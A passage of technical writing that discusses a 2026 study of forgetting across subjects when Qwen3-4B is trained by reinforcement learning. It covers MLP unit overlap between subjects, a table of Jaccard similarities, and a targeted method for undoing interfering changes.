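Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, measured overlap between whole subjects instead of between single prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

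For each subject and layer, they listed the 10% of MLP units with the largest average activations and computed the Jaccard similarity of the lists. They did the same for the 10% of units that training on each subject had changed most. The last column shows each similarity as the share of one list that also appears in the other.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Share of units in common |
|---|---|---|
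| Most active: mathematics and question answering | 0.515 | 68% |
| Most active: creative writing and each other subject | 0.263–0.296 | 42–46% |
| Most changed: any two subjects | below 0.19 | below 32% |
| Two random lists | about 0.05 | 10% |

Training on question answering thus mostly changed different units from training on mathematics, even though the two subjects use many of the same units. Ding and colleagues argue that the damage occurs through these shared units. We would expect something similar from the fixed-gate theorem, where training on one input affects another only through paths active for both. The scores are also consistent with this argument, since mathematics lost 6.6 points during the question-answering stage and 2.2 during creative writing.

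Overlap doesn't determine whether training on one subject helps or harms another. Training on code and on mathematics pushed the weights of the units they both changed in similar directions, and training on code helped with mathematics. For mathematics and question answering, the changes conflicted in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. Ding and colleagues used shared activity, the size of the change and its direction to select which question-answering changes to undo. With a budget of 9.8%, this recovered 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy lost during question-answering training. The result supports using the three signals together, but doesn't show how much overlap contributed.

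These lists also differ greatly from active paths. A unit is listed if its average activation over a subject is large, regardless of whether its gate is open on a particular prompt. Units that are strongly active on nearly all text would appear on every list and raise the similarity between every pair of subjects. This may be why even creative writing shares more than four times as many units with the other subjects as chance would predict. Even if two subjects had identical lists, their prompts could activate different combinations of those units.
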